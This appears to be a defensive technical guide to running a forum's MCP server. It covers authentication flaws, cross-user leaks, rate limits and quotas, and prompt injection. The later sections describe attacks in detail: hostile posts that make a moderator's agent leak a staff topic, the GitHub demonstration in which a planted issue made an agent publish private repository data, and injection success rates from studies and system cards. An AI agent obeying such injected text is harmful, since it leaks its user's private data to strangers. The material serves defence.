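Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional, which is reasonable given how varied MCP servers are. A server that returns only public threads exposes no private data, and requiring a login would keep out visitors who could read the same threads in a browser.

Local programs can't use the login procedure because it depends on web addresses, headers and status codes, which the local connection doesn't have. Under the specification, they should instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings available to the program when it starts. The person who starts Discourse's program is normally the person whose key it uses, so a second login would add little.

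The weakness is that the key stays on the computer. Discourse's documentation recommends putting it in a separate profile file to keep it off the command line, but other software running under the same user account may be able to read that file. A User API key also isn't tied to the MCP program, so anyone who copies it can use it from another machine until the member revokes it or it expires, by default after 180 days without use.

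MCP's history also helps explain why many servers have no login. The first version, released in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. OAuth 2.1 was added in March 2025, and a rule that each token must be intended for a specific server was added in June. Operators who copied an early example may never have updated their servers.

### How deployed servers authenticate callers

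In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many servers let anyone in. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an opening MCP request, and 7,973 replied correctly. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these and found only one that was not an MCP server.

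| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers the team examined more closely were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the 40 percent figure is less alarming than it looks. But one belonged to a company that had meant to use it internally, and anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

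The figures are also more accurate as counts of network addresses than of operators. The team removed duplicates by address and port, but a later manual review of 1,118 servers found 387 redundant, for example because several copies belonged to one service. The two search engines can also miss servers behind firewalls and content delivery networks, which many large websites use. The survey therefore probably represents small and experimental servers better than platforms like Stack Overflow.

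Zhou and colleagues then tested OAuth logins for nine kinds of flaw. All 119 servers they could test had at least one. On 114 of them, an anonymous caller could register an application with any redirect address. On 81, the login worked without PKCE or with a weakened form of it, and 72 didn't show users where the login code would go.

An attacker can combine these flaws. On the home repair forum, the attacker would register an application called HomeHelper with a redirect address on the attacker's website, then send a member the login link. The member would see the forum's real login page and a familiar name, and approve the request. The authorization code would go to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token and use the MCP server as that member.

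The team found a flaw in every server it tested, but it tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long. The sample therefore excluded servers whose operators register applications in advance, which can't have the most common flaw. Open registration exists almost entirely to accept addresses from unknown applications. This becomes dangerous when the consent page hides the address, because the member then has no way to notice the theft.

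The paper recommends refusing any login without proper PKCE, always showing the redirect address, and replacing open registration with the published files described above. The forum's operator can do all three before launch.

Other surveys also found weak authentication to be common, including *Exposed by Design* (2026), which reports it on 380 of 414 audited servers. A good hosting service may prevent much of this. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) compared servers hosted by Smithery, which puts a login in front of every server, with servers hosted elsewhere. None of Smithery's servers let callers in without authentication, but 35 percent of the others did. That 35 percent is only seven servers, so the exact figure means little, but Smithery's login is a plausible explanation for the difference because customers get it even if they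 didn't think to add one.

### When the server has more authority than the caller

Even after a proper login, the server can misuse its own authority on someone else's behalf, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Suppose the home repair forum's operator gives the MCP server an all-users key, because one key is easier to manage than thousands. A member's agent calls `read_topic` with the number of a staff topic. The server fetches the topic as `system`, and Discourse returns it because an administrator may read everything. The request doesn't identify the member, so only a check in the MCP server's code could stop the leak.

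The safest remedy is to withhold that authority from the server. If the server reads public threads without a key, a forgotten permission check can't expose a staff topic.

Model Context Protocol describes a subtler version that affects servers connecting AI applications to someone else's platform. For example, a hypothetical company called ForumBridge offers one MCP server for many hobby forums. It uses a single client ID at the home repair forum for all its customers. When a member approves ForumBridge in March, the forum stores a cookie in the member's browser so that it won't have to ask again.

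In April, an attacker registers a new application with ForumBridge, giving their own website as the redirect address, and sends the member a link that starts a login. When the member opens it, the forum recognizes ForumBridge's ID and the cookie, skips the consent page, and sends a code to ForumBridge. ForumBridge then sends its own code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can now use the forum through ForumBridge as the member, who never approved the new application.

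The forum and ForumBridge each followed a rule that seemed sensible, but together they mistakenly treated the member's consent to ForumBridge as consent to every application that connects through it. ForumBridge has to show its own consent page for each new application before it contacts the forum. The page must show the application's name, the permissions it requests and the redirect address. ForumBridge must also accept only the exact redirect address that the application registered.

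### Forwarded tokens

Under the protocol, an MCP server may accept only tokens issued for it and may not send them on to another service. This rules out passing the member's token straight to the forum as a way to avoid using a powerful key.

Checking which server an incoming token was meant for prevents the operator of one server from impersonating members on another. If the home repair forum shares a login system with a gardening forum, the gardening forum's MCP server still receives tokens from everyone who uses it. Without the check, a dishonest operator of that server can present those tokens to the home repair forum's server and act as any member who belongs to both forums.

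Forwarding a token causes trouble even when everyone is honest. If the forum's ordinary interface accepts the same token, an application can skip the MCP server and the limits its operator built in. Calls may also appear in the forum's logs under the wrong program, which makes incidents harder to investigate.

The MCP server therefore needs separate credentials for the forum, except for public searches. For posting, each member could approve a User API key with the `write` scope, which the server would use only for that member. An all-users key restricted to posting would save members a second approval, but a bug could publish one member's reply under another's name. The second approval seems worth the inconvenience, although the operator would then have to protect a store of members' keys.

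### Leaks between users of a shared server

A remote server handles requests from many members at once, and it must keep their private data separate. Suppose the server keeps recent search results in memory to save time, and files them under the search words alone. One member searches their own inbox for "pressure valve". If another member then searches for the same words, they get the first member's messages, even though both logged in correctly and have valid tokens. To prevent this, the server must store private results, drafts and keys under the member's ID, and it must take that ID from the verified token rather than from anything the client sends.

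The project management company Asana runs an MCP server that lets AI assistants search for tasks, create them and write reports about them. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that Asana released the server on May 1, 2025, apparently with a bug that could show customers' data to users in other organizations. This could have included information about projects, teams and tasks, but only what the MCP user had permission to see. Asana found the bug on June 4 and took the server offline.

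There was no sign of an attack, or that anyone had looked at another organization's data. In its notice, Asana blamed a bug in its own code. It didn't say publicly whether a shared cache, a mixed-up credential or a missing check had caused the problem, but promised customers a detailed report on request.

Asana took longer to explain the problem than to fix it. On June 5, it posted that the server was "undergoing maintenance", according to IsDown's archive of status messages, *Outage in Asana* (2025). Asana didn't mention a bug in these messages until June 16, the day it notified customers. It asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs and made them reconnect to the server manually. Customers could request logs to see whether the bug might have affected them. Lyons (2025) quotes UpGuard's research director, Greg Pollock, advising companies to isolate customers strictly from one another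 and to "log everything". Without such logs, the home repair forum's operator couldn't tell the plumber whether a stranger had received the plumber's messages.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, looked for a related weakness they call caller identity confusion, in which a server obtains permission once and then uses it for whoever calls next. They analyzed the code of 6,137 open-source MCP servers and ran some of the tools when the code alone was inconclusive. They judged 2,846 of the servers, or 46.4 percent, insecure.

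That percentage overstates the danger of leaks between users because it includes servers that don't check permissions at all, and because the collection includes local programs that serve only one person. A program on the boiler owner's laptop is supposed to reuse the owner's key. The pattern closest to the name, in which a server checks permission once and stores the result for later calls, was the rarest of the three the team counted, with 242 cases. About 85 percent of the projects had 50 or fewer stars on GitHub, a rough sign that few people use them. In tests on a sample of projects, the detector missed 7 to 10 percent of what it should have found about authorization.

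In the same analysis, however, only about 35 percent of projects with more than 1,000 stars passed, compared with 48 percent of the least popular. In a separate review of 87 widely used projects, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server. An operator who installs a well-known server shouldn't assume that other users have already checked how it keeps callers apart.

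### Whose instructions the agent follows

Even if an operator avoids all these mistakes, the agent could still follow the wrong person's instructions. Authorization limits what the agent may do, but it can't show whether an action came from the member's request or from a post the agent read.

Willison (2025) discusses a demonstration of this problem with the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software that companies use to handle support requests. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI agent. When an employee asks an agent to deal with the ticket, the agent follows those instructions with the employee's access to internal data, so the outsider doesn't need to log in as an employee or steal a token. The agent can also copy the data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

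On the home repair forum, a moderator might ask an agent to summarize a long argument about gas boilers. One of the posts contains an instruction to find the staff topic about the post's author and paste its contents into a reply. If the agent obeys, the server receives a valid token, issued for that server, with permission to read and post. The moderator is allowed to open the staff topic and reply in the thread, so both calls pass the server's permission checks. An agent with only an anonymous visitor's access could be fooled just as easily, but it couldn't open the staff topic or post the reply.

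## Setting rate limits and quotas

An agent that reads only public threads and follows only its user's instructions can still cause trouble by doing too much. Model Context Protocol requires rate limits but doesn't specify their values, so the operator has to choose them. The operator can also set a quota, which caps the total number of calls or actions over a longer period, such as a day.

### Calls, posts read and posts written

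Agents can overload the forum's computers, copy its contents or flood it with posts, and no single count measures all of these well.

The number of calls is a fair measure of load as long as no call can fetch too much text. Discourse's program truncates each post to 50,000 characters by default, according to Glama's copy of the documentation. If the program reads 50 posts at once, one call could in theory fetch 2.5 million characters, while another fetches a two-line reply. The operator should therefore cap how much each call can fetch before limiting the number of calls.

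Counting the posts returned is a better way to limit copying than counting calls. Twenty calls for five posts each return as many posts as one call for 100, but they use up twenty times as much of a limit on calls.

A limit meant to prevent flooding should count posts created. A member's agent might search 50 times and write one reply, and only the reply makes work for moderators. If the home repair forum limited each agent to ten calls of any kind a day, an agent could still publish ten bad replies, while a member asking two boiler questions that take six calls each would run out partway through the second.

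### Fixed windows and token buckets

The simplest way to enforce a limit is a fixed window. For example, the server counts calls from 9:00 to 9:01, refuses any above the limit, and starts again from zero at 9:01. Splunk, whose software searches companies' computer logs, does this on its MCP server. Splunk's *MCP Server rate limiting* describes one limit for all tools together and a separate one for each tool, both unset until an administrator chooses a number.

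A fixed window allows a burst where two windows meet. With a limit of 60 calls a minute, an agent can make 60 calls in the last second before 9:01 and another 60 in the first second after it.

A token bucket gives finer control over bursts. The bucket holds at most B tokens, which are unrelated to access tokens, and refills at r tokens per second. Each call uses one token, and the server refuses calls when the bucket is empty. In any period of T seconds, an agent can make at most B + rT calls, because the bucket starts with at most B tokens and gains at most rT more.

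```text
tokens = min(B, tokens + r * seconds_since_last_check)
if tokens >= cost:
    tokens = tokens - cost
    run the call
else:
    refuse; the caller should wait (cost - tokens) / r seconds
```

This code counts calls when the cost is 1 per call. To count posts instead, the operator sets the cost to the number of posts requested and makes B at least as large as the biggest request.

Suppose the home repair forum uses a bucket of 10 tokens and adds one every six seconds. The six calls for a boiler question can go through at once. An agent can make at most 20 calls in a minute and 14,410 in a day. The daily maximum depends almost entirely on the refill rate, because a full bucket adds only 10 calls.

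Many services combine a short-term limit with a long-term one. Stack Overflow's *Rate Limiting and Throttling*, which covers the company's product for private teams, describes a default limit of 50 requests in two seconds and a token bucket for longer periods. If members have to understand a daily quota, a counter that resets at midnight is easier to explain than a token bucket. An agent can use two days' quota within minutes around midnight, but that does little harm if the short-term limit still applies.

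Any of these methods can fail if the server runs as several copies. Splunk counts separately on each machine, so four copies, each with a limit of 60 calls a minute, could let through 240. An exact quota still needs a shared record of calls, even though the July 2026 revision removed the need for a shared record of sessions.

According to the *MCP error catalog* of World Monitor, a dashboard of world events, the server reserves a place in the daily quota in one indivisible step before it runs the tool, so two simultaneous calls can't both take the last place.

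### Limits in use

The last column of the table shows how much one caller could do by running at the limit all day. The "+" for Slack, a workplace chat service, means that the real limit may be higher. Quo, a business phone service (*Rate limits*, 2026), and Mathub, a collaboration site (*Rate Limiting*), show what happens without a daily quota.

| Service | Limit | Most in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
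| Stack Overflow's MCP server | 100 calls a day per user | 100 calls |
| Discourse's program, writing | About one write a second | 86,400 writes |
| Discourse's program, reading | 50 search results; 50 posts per thread read (100 in Glama's summary); 50,000 characters per post | Depends on the forum's own limits |
| Slack, searching channels | 20+ calls a minute | 28,800+ calls |
| Slack, reading a thread | 50+ calls a minute | 72,000+ calls |
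| Slack, reading a file | 100+ calls a minute | 144,000+ calls |
| LessWrong | 100 entries per list | Not stated |
| Mathub, forum writing | 10 writes a minute per bot | 14,400 writes |
| World Monitor, Pro users | 60 requests a minute and 50 tool calls a day | 50 tool calls |
| Quo | 10 requests a second per key | 864,000 requests |

World Monitor's limit of 60 requests a minute would allow 86,400 requests a day without the quota. Together, the rate limit and quota let an agent work quickly for a short time but stop it from continuing all night.

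Slack has separate rules for sending messages and for searching messages and files, which are probably the tools agents want most. It applies the same limits whether a program uses the MCP server or Slack's ordinary API. On other platforms, the two can have different limits. For example, the directory Claude Marketplaces lists an MCP server that uses Stack Exchange's ordinary API. A registered key raises that API's quota from about 300 requests a day to about 10,000, which is 100 times the cap on Stack Exchange's official MCP server.

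Discourse's limit of one write per second applies only inside the user's own program, so the home repair forum needs its own limits, preferably set in the forum software.

### Copying a million posts

Suppose the home repair forum adopts Stack Overflow's quota of 100 calls a day and lets `read_topic` return up to 100 posts. Copying one million posts takes at least 10,000 calls, which would take one account at least 100 days. Someone with 100 accounts could finish in a day.

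A second quota, of 1,000 posts a day, slows copying. At five posts per call, a boiler question that reads from threads five times uses 25 posts, so the quota allows 40 such questions a day. The member would reach the limit of 100 calls first, after 16 questions. A copier with one account now needs 1,000 days, and one with 100 accounts needs ten.

The operator should count requests by account. If each access token has its own quota, a member who connects three applications gets three times the quota, and a member could connect more applications just to get around the limit. Counting by IP address is worse for AI applications that run on their maker's servers, because thousands of members may share a few addresses.

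Accounts are easy to create, though, so new ones need lower limits. If accounts in their first month can read 100 posts a day through the server, 100 new accounts would take 100 days to copy a forum of a million posts. But 10,000 new accounts could do it in a day. The operator can prevent this with a shared quota for all new accounts, for example 10,000 posts a day. Copying the forum through new accounts then takes at least 100 days, however many the copier registers.

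Someone copying the site's content can use up the shared quota early in the day and leave nothing for newcomers' agents. A shared quota seems acceptable on a forum where newcomers can still read every public thread in a browser, but it would be a poor choice for a site they can reach only through agents.

These quotas give the operator time to notice copying, since 100 accounts that each read exactly 1,000 posts every day behave very differently from people looking for help with a boiler. They don't protect posts that a scraper can download from the website, and they can't stop a copier who lets the accounts age for a month.

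### A post every second

Discourse's program spaces out new posts "to avoid flooding", according to the agent guide that Glama reproduces. A limit of one write a second prevents sudden bursts but still allows 86,400 posts a day, more than if each of the forum's 50,000 members posted once.

Limiting an agent's daily posts through spacing alone would make conversation difficult. For a limit of five posts a day, the server would have to make the agent wait almost five hours between posts. Someone using the agent to ask about a boiler couldn't thank a plumber for replying and then answer a follow-up question on the same evening. A quota of five posts a day, with a short pause between posts, allows this conversation and still stops the agent after five.

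The total number of agent replies matters more to moderators than the number from any one account. If moderators can carefully read 50 extra replies a day, the operator should cap replies from all agents combined at 50 a day, in addition to any human approval before posting. Per-account quotas then mainly stop one member's agent from using up the shared limit.

An agent can also post twice by accident. By default, Discourse's program gives up on a request after 15 seconds. If a slow forum publishes the reply a second later, the agent may assume the call failed and send the reply again. The server should refuse a second reply with the same text from the same account in the same thread.

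The home repair forum could start with these numbers and adjust them after watching real use for a month:

| Limit | Established account | New account | Shared cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term calls | Bucket of 10, one added every six seconds | Same | What the forum's computers handle in a load test |
| Calls per day | 100 | 30 | None |
| Posts read per day | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 for all new accounts |
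| Replies per day | 5, once writing opens | 0 | 50 for all agents |

### Counting by tool

A gateway in front of the server can apply these limits by reading the tool's name from the `Mcp-Name` header. In most of the cases the Agentic AI Foundation had seen, nobody wrote such rules before the July revision introduced that header. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Standardization* found that 9 of 11 popular rate-limiting products could work with headers.

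The gateway can keep a separate counter for each combination of account and tool. The home repair forum can then set a strict limit for `create_reply` and a generous one for `search_topics`. The gateway should identify the account from the verified access token.

The revision also lets a server mark an argument for clients to copy into a header. If the forum marks the `max_posts` argument of `read_topic` this way, a request for 100 posts arrives with the header `Mcp-Param-Max-Posts: 100`, and the gateway can deduct 100 posts from the member's quota. This deducts too much if the thread has only three posts. The server should keep the final count, since it can record how many posts it returned.

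A gateway can't trust the tool name in the header of a request from an older client, because earlier versions of the protocol didn't require servers to check that headers match the message. The proposal recommends refusing these requests. A forum that wants to support older clients can instead count their calls inside the MCP server, after the server reads the message.

### Calls that a client can skip

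Caching lowers the load without refusing requests. Some results now include a `ttlMs` field, which sets how many milliseconds a client may reuse them. In an example from *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the value is 300,000, so a client can reuse its saved tool list for five minutes and requests a new one only if it needs the list after that.

Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires caching hints for lists of tools and for resources, among other results, but not for tool calls. A client therefore gets no standard hint about how long it can reuse the results of a boiler search. The forum could offer its guide to common boiler faults as a resource, which clients could keep for an hour. The saved copy would remain after an author deleted the guide, so the caching time should be short for anything members might want to withdraw.

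A second field, `cacheScope`, controls whether shared caches may serve one user's result to another. The home repair forum can mark its tool list as public as long as every caller sees the same tools, but must mark it as private once only eligible members see `create_reply`.

The server can also save the results of common public searches. Stack Overflow (2026) describes millions of agents rediscovering the same bug fixes. It was promoting a separate service for agents, but repeated questions are common on any forum. If 30 agents ask about falling boiler pressure on the first cold morning, the forum needs to run the search only once.

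### What an agent should do after a refusal

On the web, a server usually refuses excess requests with status code 429 and a `Retry-After` header that gives the number of seconds to wait. Zuplo, a company that sells gateways, pointed out that the November 2025 version of the protocol didn't include this convention. The July rules for tools require a limit but still don't specify how to refuse calls that exceed it.

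The home repair forum should treat the two cases differently. If an agent calls too quickly, a 429 with a wait of six seconds lets the client pause without involving the model. If the daily quota has run out, the model needs to know, so that it can tell the user and stop. A tool error suits this case because clients are supposed to pass it to the model:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
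    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Daily limit of 100 calls reached. Calls will work again after 00:00 UTC."
      }
    ],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The agent should wait at least as long as the server specifies. Stack Overflow's *Throttles* requires this of programs that use the interface for its teams product, and also tells them not to make essentially the same request more than once a minute. If the server doesn't specify a wait, the agent can double its own after each failure, a method called exponential backoff. The MOT history API's *Rate limits* explains this method to developers who use the British government service for vehicle test records. It also sets a quota of 500,000 requests a day, and anyone who exceeds it loses access for the next 24 hours.

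Agents should also add a random delay before retrying. Nexla's *Rate Limiting & Error Handling* warns that retries at fixed intervals can arrive together when a rate-limit window resets. If 200 agents all retry at exactly 9:01, the forum gets the same burst again.

Retries also need a limit. Discourse's program stops after three attempts, but retries can multiply when several layers make them. If the program tries each request three times, the host runs each failing call three times, and the model issues that call three times, one search becomes 27 requests.

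*Sanity MCP Server Error*, a user's bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a client that ignored a rate limit. Cursor repeatedly requested the tool list and fetched resources from the MCP server of Sanity, a content management company, until the server returned a 429 error. According to the report, Cursor ignored the waiting time and retried immediately, then showed no tools or resources until the user restarted it. This is one user's account of one client, but the operator can't assume that other clients will obey rate limits.

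Those requests were for lists and resources, so a quota that counts them could run out before the member asks anything. World Monitor leaves requests for the tool list out of its daily cap. The home repair forum should do the same but keep a short-term limit on them. It should also refuse excess calls before searching the database, so that each refusal takes little computing power.

### Bots, readers and other front ends

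Agents already account for a noticeable share of use at some services. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, says in the announcement of the July revision that agents make nearly 20 percent of the company's monthly interactive queries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The people behind those queries are paying customers, but a free forum has to pay for the extra load itself.

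Community sites also get unwanted automated traffic. Reddit cited scraping when it closed its anonymous routes, and LessWrong has dealt with swarms of bots that sometimes try to download everything. Neither account includes load measurements, so operators should check their own forum's logs before copying another site's restrictions.

A limit meant for bots can also block people who want to read. One LessWrong member was rebuilding a tool for catching up on weeks or months of comments. The site's interface couldn't skip back more than about 2,000 comments, so the tool couldn't show anything older than a few weeks. An alternative website for reading LessWrong uses the same interface and hit the same limit.

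The site's team first suspected that the limit on skipping down a list was there because of bots. Another explanation was that skipping too far sometimes made database searches extremely slow. The developers then added date filters, which let the tool request older comments without skipping thousands of newer ones. This gave the reader access to the archive without removing the limit.

The home repair forum should look for a similar solution before it refuses a legitimate reader. For example, `list_new_topics` could accept a date range, while the daily quota still limits how many posts an agent can read. An alternative front end needs a different arrangement, because it may send hundreds of people's requests from one address. The forum's operator can register the front end, give it a key with a larger quota and ask the people who run it to limit their own users. This is better than holding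 the front end to a single reader's quota.

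## How a hostile post can take over the agent that reads it

The moderator's agent could obey a stranger's post because a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. The most robust current models obey such posts far less often than models did in 2025, but even a low failure rate matters on a site where many agents read the same thread.

### Why a post can work as a command

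The model reads the user's question and the forum's posts as one stream of text. Markers show where a tool result starts and ends, and AI companies train their models to give less weight to instructions inside those markers. But the model learns this from examples, and nothing in it enforces this as a strict rule. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in MCP systems generally, where data and executable instructions often share one context without strong isolation.

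Software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, a visitor types a database command into a field meant for a surname, and a poorly programmed website runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the surname separately from the command. They can't do the same with a language model, because it receives instructions and other text through the same channel. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) adds that these models are useful because they follow instructions in text, so developers can't simply remove that ability.

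This is a particular problem on a home repair forum, where most good answers are instructions. If a plumber tells the boiler's owner to close a valve and watch the gauge overnight, the agent should pass those instructions on. A hostile post contains instructions that the agent itself can carry out, such as opening the member's inbox. The model has to work out who each instruction is for and whether the user would want it followed. Its output also varies from run to run, so a post that fails fifty times may succeed on the next attempt.

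An attacker needs only a forum account to plant such a post. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document reporting the model's test results, Anthropic points out that one hostile text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a victim. A forum makes this easier because members' agents search for posts there. For example, an attacker who writes a post about boilers that lose pressure overnight can expect agents to read it every winter.

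Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which people trick a model directly into doing something embarrassing. In a prompt injection attack, the victim is the member whose agent read the post. A forum operator who confuses this with jailbreaking might leave the problem to the AI companies.

### The GitHub demonstration

In May 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs showed how such an attack could work through GitHub's official MCP server. On GitHub, a repository holds a project's files, an issue is a bug report or suggestion, and a pull request is a proposed change to the files. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository.

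In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs used a test account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They planted an issue on the public repository asking for more information about the project's author. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request on the public one. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America. The attacker did not need the owner's password or access token.

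| What the agent did | Why GitHub allowed it |
|---|---|
| Read the issues on the public repository | Anyone may read them |
| Read files in private repositories | The owner had connected the agent to an account that may read them |
| Opened a pull request on the public repository | The owner may propose changes there |

GitHub's server had no basis for refusing any of these calls. It didn't receive the conversation, so it couldn't detect that a stranger's issue had prompted the agent to open the private files. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes everything in the attack as "working as designed".

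Invariant Labs therefore called the fault architectural and said GitHub couldn't fix it with server patches alone. Any agent that used the server was exposed, whichever model or client it ran on. A server can still reduce the risk, and the next section covers the filters GitHub later added.

The researchers recommended limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, and to one repository per session. Software enforces the one-repository rule by comparing each call with earlier ones and blocking any that names a different repository. Under this rule, the agent in the demonstration could still have read the hostile issue, but not the private files afterwards. Invariant Labs was promoting a product that enforces such rules, but the reasoning applies equally to other suppliers' software.

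On the home repair forum, a similar rule would stop an agent from opening private messages after it has read a public thread. The host is the best place to enforce this rule because the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so the forum's server can no longer easily identify which calls belong to one conversation.

A careful user could also have stopped the attack, because Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default. But Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

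### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison considers an agent vulnerable to this kind of theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". He had worried about users connecting several servers that together meet all three conditions, but in his note on the demonstration, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he points out that GitHub's server meets them by itself.

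The table applies the test to the home repair forum.

| What the agent can use | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public threads | Only what the member has told the agent | Yes | None through the forum |
| Public threads and private messages | The member's inbox | Yes | None through the forum |
| Public threads, private messages and replies | The member's inbox | Yes | A public reply |
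| Public threads and replies | Only what the member has told the agent | Yes | A public reply |
| Public threads, and e-mail through another server | The member's mailbox | Yes | An outgoing e-mail |

When private messages and replies are switched on, the forum has the same problem as GitHub's server. An agent that reads a hostile post could look up the plumber's message in the member's inbox and paste it into a public thread. The inbox itself also contains untrusted content, because another member can send a hostile message directly to their target.

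The example forum withholds private messages, which removes most of the private data that the forum itself could supply. But a member may have told the agent their address, or that their house will be empty next week. If the agent can post replies, an attacker could use a hostile post to try to extract these details too.

Withholding the reply tool blocks the obvious way to send stolen data out, but the host may provide others. Willison mentions making web requests, loading an image, and even showing a link for the user to click, because a web address can contain stolen text. A search query also sends text out of the conversation. Normally only the forum's operator receives it, but anyone could read it if the forum displayed recent searches publicly.

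The last row is the hardest for the operator, who can't see which other servers a member has connected. Even if the forum exposes only public threads, one of them could lead an agent to forward the member's e-mail. Willison found that companies usually fixed such attacks in their own products by blocking the way data could leave. No single company can do this for a user who combines tools from different sources, so he advises users to avoid the combination.

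The three conditions cover theft, but a hostile post can do other damage. An agent that can reply but has no private data could still publish dangerous advice about gas pipes under a member's name. (A later section covers approving replies before they appear.) Even an agent that can only read might recommend the attacker's repair company to the boiler's owner. Operators using Willison's test should also ask what the agent could change and what it could persuade its user to do.

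### Attack rates through MCP tools

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to measure how much MCP itself contributes to the risk. They ran 847 attack scenarios with three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They tested the models with the same kinds of tools and the same attack texts, both through MCP and through direct function calls. Four of the five MCP servers handled files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, and the researchers built the fifth to behave maliciously.

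| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in data the agent retrieves | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Text from one server triggers calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

The attacks in the top two rows are most like a hostile forum post, which reaches the model inside a tool's result. About half of them worked. The bottom row seems to show that MCP doubles the risk, an increase Maloyan and Namiot attribute to the protocol's failure to isolate servers from each other and to mark where text came from. This result is harder to apply to the home repair forum because some of their scenarios assume that an attacker controls a server, while the forum's server is honest and only its posts may be hostile.

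All three models are also old by 2026 standards. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same experiments and limits the results to the agents, scenarios and MCP configurations tested.

Attacks also succeeded more often when more servers were connected. The success rate was 47.8 percent when the attacker controlled the user's only server, and 78.3 percent when the attacker controlled one of five. A member who connects a forum, a mailbox, a calendar and a folder of files gives an attacker more tools to use, even if each server is well built.

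Many published attack rates for MCP measure tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 20 agents in which these attacks succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against the most vulnerable agent. An ordinary member of the home repair forum can't attack this way because the operator writes the tool descriptions, so the figure is a poor estimate of the danger from posts.

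A low attack success rate can also be misleading. *Log-To-Leak* (2026), another study of hostile tool descriptions, found that its attack failed with GPT-5 on two servers partly because of compatibility problems with tool calls. The agent didn't reach the hostile instruction, so the result is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 would have resisted it.

### What the system cards report

Current models do much better in tests published by Anthropic. For its September 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions, selecting ones that worked against several models. The benchmark measures how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts.

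| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 percent within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. An operator can't choose which model a member uses, so these differences matter more to the forum than the best score. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, with a rate of 4.1 percent within 15 attempts. No attack succeeded in the tool-use scenarios, which resemble an agent calling a forum's server.

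The results depend heavily on the test. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases, compared with 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. By September, Opus 5's figure had risen to 4.8 percent on a new version of the test. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the new version also included cases in which Anthropic's safeguards passed a request to an older model.

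A fixed collection of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can change an attack that fails. Anthropic therefore uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer models. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning on. "Probes" are detectors that inspect each tool result for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

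| Model | Earlier Shade | Earlier Shade, with probes | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 resisted the earlier attacker better than either Fable model but did worst of all against the stronger one. A good score against earlier attacks evidently doesn't guarantee much about later ones. Probes helped every model in the table, but even with probes on, the stronger attacker found at least one successful attack against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

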